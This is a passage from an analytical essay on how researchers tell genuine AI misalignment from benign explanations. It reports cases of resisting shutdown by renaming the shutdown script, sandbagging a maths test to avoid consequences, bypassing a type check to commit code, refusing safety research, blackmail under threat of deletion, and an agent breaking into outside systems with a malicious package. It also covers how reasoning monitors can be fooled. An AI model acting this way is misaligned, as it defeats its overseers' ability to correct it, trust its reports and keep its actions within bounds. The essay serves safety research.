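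In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro fetches maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem comes a message that the next fetch will shut down the machine. If the model obeys, it can never submit its answers. The researchers counted any response except an immediate fetch as a failure to comply, so even a model that paused to save its work failed. They ran each version 1,000 times:

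| What the model read | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| The task, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The task, and an instruction to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| The task, and a statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original task, with the shutdown coming only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

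In the second version, the model's failures included renaming the shutdown script and removing its permission to run. In 89% of these failures, the model raised the possibility in its reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The clearer statement also worked for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

The last two rows are the best evidence against self-preservation as the motive. A model that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist when it was about to be replaced, and just as much reason after it had finished its task. The third row is weaker evidence, because a model could have a motive to resist and still obey a clear order.

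One reader objected that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Adding the instruction would then stop the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the investigators replied that a model trying to finish its current task is enough to explain the results, and that a tendency which instructions can override is much less dangerous than a lasting goal that the model holds itself. The two mostly agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about how worrying it was.

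Another reader doubted that the second version was ambiguous at all, because someone sitting a maths quiz who had agreed to let an official take their pen wouldn't hide the pen. The investigators answered that Gemini seemed to treat the situation more like an escape room, where a sudden announcement is probably part of the game.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and agreed that they resisted mainly to complete the task. It disputed that clear instructions solve the problem, because the same statement about priority had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested. Google DeepMind had tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own. Palisade also pointed out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour, so it matters how long each side searched. It said it had found the resistance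 on about its second attempt.

Google DeepMind said the results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but the model's behaviour depends so heavily on the wording of the instructions that this set-up can't measure one. In a later study by Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of the most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts this as some evidence that leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that the task involved no significant harm.

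An agent that renames its shutdown script after being told to allow shutdown is dangerous even if it was only trying to finish the task, but in that case the remedy would start with clearer instructions.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The second case concerns a model that avoided tedious work. The investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking to set up an automatic check on a code library and then commit one small file (save it to the project's history). The check looks for type errors, which are places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions and commit the file some other way. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

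Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", along with claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* outlines how the investigators tested three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi doesn't want to do the work | It uses workarounds less often when there are fewer errors | The rate fell smoothly as the errors decreased |
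| Kimi wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | When someone describes the task and asks what to do, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never gave this advice |
| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | If it can choose how much of its work a reviewer sees, it chooses a narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work | The investigators never saw this |

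They conclude that Kimi is genuinely lazy, but that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks because it also fits a more respectable motive. An engineer who thinks it unreasonable to repair half a library for one small file would also do more of the repairs when there were fewer errors. The second test addresses this possibility, but only if Kimi's advice about the task reflects what it believed while doing it.

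The third result is the least certain, as the investigators acknowledge. Kimi might have realised it was in a test, failed to understand the choice of review, or known it was disobeying but been unwilling to cover it up. Suppose an overseer starts with a 30% probability that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. If half of models that knew this would hide their work, finding no cover-up lowers the probability to about 18%. If only one in ten would, it falls to about 28%.

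The test also gives some evidence against concealment, but less evidence about whether Kimi knew it was disobeying. The difference matters because an action counts as misalignment if the model knew it violated the user's intent, and a model can know this without hiding anything. Kimi's claim that its approach was more proper than the user's suggests that it at least knew the user had asked for something else.

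The investigators advise changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, unless other evidence shows that the test would have detected the motive. This reduces the risk of clearing a misaligned model too easily, but it also means that investigators can be fairly confident about why a model took a shortcut and still be unable to rule out intent.

### Ten cases with benign explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. They fall roughly into five groups:

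| Explanation | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model thought someone was attacking or tricking it | Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted defamatory ones; Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research |
| The instructions were ambiguous or in conflict | Models disabled the shutdown mechanism; Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule about which tool to use when the tool failed; DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test |
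| The model took the situation for a puzzle, simulation or test | Gemini 3.1 Pro took undesirable actions; Gemini models recognised a test for misbehaviour and misbehaved on purpose |
| The prompt encouraged drastic action | Models blackmailed people when threatened with deletion |
| The model was overzealous or judged badly | Claude Mythos Preview used methods its users would not endorse; Kimi K2 Thinking copied practice answers into a prompt it had to improve |

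Most of these explanations concern how the model understood its situation. An overseer who knew the list would start with better alternative explanations than "it was confused". This sort of knowledge seemed to help doctors.

The list can't show how often worrying behaviour is benign, though. The essay's stated aim is to "beat the reader over the head" with the point, so it collects cases that support it and doesn't report how many investigations ended without a benign explanation. At least five of the ten cases come from people in the same research programme, and nearly all concern tests that researchers designed. Even if ten randomly chosen incidents all turned out to be benign, up to about a quarter of all incidents could still be misalignment.

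Some of the explanations are also not very reassuring. In the blackmail case, removing a line that told the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% of runs, so the line explains much of the blackmail but not all of it. Claude Mythos Preview took risky actions because it was eager to finish its tasks, and doing so would count as misalignment if it knew that the user would object.

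### The dispute over o3

The maths test in the list led to a dispute about whether investigators had excused real misbehaviour. In this test, the model finds a document saying that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, the developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of the subject. Some models then get answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They may do so to avoid the consequences, or because they take the document as an instruction to score badly.

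Singh and Kroiz found many signs of the second explanation in R1's reasoning. They designed two changes to make the user's wishes clearer without telling the model to do its best:

- The first removed the sentence "We want to see if you can be deployed", lengthened the document and added a comment marking the section on consequences as meant for developers only.
- The second moved that section into a record of past changes. A note there said that the policy still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it.

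Both changes removed most of R1's sandbagging, and they worked on o3 too. Singh and Kroiz initially wrote that confusion explained almost all of both models' behaviour, though they said they were less sure about o3 because they could not read its full reasoning.

A co-author of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3 in a similar test, objected strongly. That study had varied the consequence of a high score, and o3 underperformed when the consequence was losing deployment or knowledge, but not when it was something else. If o3 had simply taken a warning about high scores as a request for low ones, it should have underperformed in the other cases too.

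The investigators reasonably answered that a confused but helpful model might react to a threat to deployment and ignore the others. According to the prompt, the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so only that threat conflicted with what the user seemed to want.

The critic then reported results from further versions of the prompt, with 200 runs each. Many versions without the sentence about deployment still led to clear sandbagging when the model stood to lose deployment or knowledge. None led to statistically significant sandbagging under the unrelated consequences. The investigators agreed that this answered their objection.

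o3's grading of its own transcripts was less useful evidence. It wrote that nobody would believe it had been confused, but a model's later judgment of a transcript doesn't necessarily reflect its reasoning at the time. It might also give the same judgment of another model's transcript if told the transcript was its own.

The two sides also disagreed about what it means when a prompt change stops the behaviour. The critic argued that some set of changes will nearly always do this, even for a model trained to sandbag. The investigators replied that they had not searched for a change that worked on o3. They had developed both of their changes on R1 and applied them to o3 once, and neither forbade sandbagging. This is a good answer to the charge that they had searched, but it doesn't show that the changes affected only the model's confusion. Telling a model that it was never supposed to see the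 consequences might also make a scheming model more cautious.

In the nightly job example, suppose the overseer adds a list of the scripts still in use and the agent stops deleting the logging script. If innocent agents would stop 95% of the time and saboteurs only 10%, the probability of sabotage falls from 20% to about 3%. But a saboteur may stop because it can no longer claim it didn't know the script was in use. If 70% of saboteurs would stop for that reason, the probability falls only to about 16%.

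The investigators withdrew their stronger wording about o3 and said they should have discussed the earlier results. They remained confident about R1, though they thought the critic's test was worth trying on that model too. The later list of ten cases includes the maths test only for R1. The critic claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from avoiding the consequences.

On this evidence, the critic seems to be right about o3, although the two versions of the test used different documents and both causes may have contributed. The investigators had considered two explanations and tested one carefully, but they could still have dismissed real misalignment as a mistake because they had not run the test in which misalignment would have led to a different result.

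### A benign explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In their reasoning, the models often called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed.

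The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic tested the simulation explanation in several ways:

- It showed fresh copies of the model the results of each action, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. They judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after about 1% of its actions.
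- It edited the transcript to make the internet look more obviously real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way.
- It added a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

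The third result looks much like the shutdown case, since a clear enough statement stopped the behaviour. An investigator who had run only that test might have concluded that the model made an honest mistake. The second result suggests otherwise, because if a belief in the simulation had been driving the model, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

The first result is also a reason for caution about the Kimi case, because a model can say very different things about a situation from outside than in the middle of a task. Kimi's advice to fix the errors may therefore not show what it believed when it avoided them.

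Anthropic calls the behaviour misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness, but found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. It is therefore hard to say whether Mythos 5 "knew" that it was violating anyone's intent. The tests were also limited because the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have made it more likely to continue, and because other language models graded most of the results.

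The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have accepted its claim that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor instructed to look for benign explanations would have found this one in the model's reasoning. To be safe, it would have to compare the explanation with the results of the model's actions, not only with what the model wrote about them.

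### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Researchers can't check an explanation against a model's true motive, but they can check whether it predicts what the model does next. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, built an automated system for this called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of a set of prompts 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
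3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, runs the target model again and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one example, a model made a coding error, and the investigating agent attributed it to misleading input names. If this is right, renaming the inputs should prevent the error.

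Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results and don't assume the written explanations are correct, since a language model wrote them and may have left things out. They gave another model, the predictor, a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some tests the predictor could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The tools often described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

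This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to read a model's motives from its internal activity. But most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in short stories, and the tools might do better with behaviours like concealment. Investigators also use the tools to look for beliefs, which the test doesn't measure directly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

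Training worked better. After training on thousands of such experiments, two models became much better at predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change their answers, although their training had included no hints. An overseer might one day ask an agent which changes to the nightly job would have kept it from deleting the logging script, and then check the answer by making those changes. That would be safer than asking the agent why it did so.

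However, accurate predictions don't settle every question about a model's intent. The explanation that o3 was confused and the explanation that it wanted to be deployed both predicted that it would stop sandbagging after certain edits. Even a large set of ordinary edits may contain few for which the two explanations predict different behavior.

Researchers can also test an investigation by creating cases with known causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a trial version in which two models send money to a misspelled address. One has secret instructions to do so, while the other does so innocently because researchers have replaced the correct address with the misspelled one everywhere it looks. A good investigation should incriminate only the first. Tests like this could measure how often investigators wrongly clear a model and how often they wrongly blame one, which none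 of the case studies can do.

### Stronger evidence for claims about intent

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers studying deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour often claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish behavioural claims about what a model does and how often, functional claims that the behaviour has some harmful effect in realistic use, and causal claims about why it happens. To support a causal claim, researchers need experiments that change the supposed cause and test other plausible explanations.

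One of their examples is the shutdown study, which they think did not separate self-preservation from ambiguous instructions or a drive to finish the task. Another is detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tried two of these on harmless text, such as sarcasm and a translation of somebody else's lie, and often got false alarms. They also trained a small model on unpopular but innocent opinions about art and style. A judge then rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned, so a similar rate after harmful training may be only weak evidence of misalignment.

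The main objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, and a missed case of misalignment could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence already justifies monitoring, further investigation and reporting. They ask only that researchers not present an uncertain cause as settled.

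This seems right, but it should apply to innocent explanations too. "The model was confused" is as much a causal claim as "the model was scheming", and needs the same tests. Most of their examples concern studies that were too quick to find misalignment, but in the o3 dispute and Anthropic's first report, people accepted an innocent cause too soon. While the cause remains uncertain, a company can describe the incident as unexplained and restrict the model in case it is misaligned.

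### What an investigation needs

A company can investigate an incident this way only if it can reproduce the incident, which requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were when the agent started. That may not be enough if the agent used outside services that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that language models could simulate the services' replies, but a capable agent might notice and behave differently. In the nightly-job case, a company that hadn't kept a copy of the folder couldn't test whether the agent would spare a faster logging script.

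Each investigation is slow, so a company can handle few false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were bad, only 1.7% of the *StepShield* monitor's flags would be correct. At one working day per investigation, the company would spend about 60 working days to find each real case. It would have to reserve full investigations for the most serious flags and use quicker checks for the rest.

Investigators also need to be able to read an agent's reasoning. A monitor may not need to if it can still predict whether the agent will misbehave. But even a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about the agent would not be enough for investigators, because they would first have to think of the right question. Few people would have thought to ask whether R1 was lying to stay consistent with an earlier copy of itself. If future models reason in a form that people can't read, investigators will need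 another source of hypotheses.
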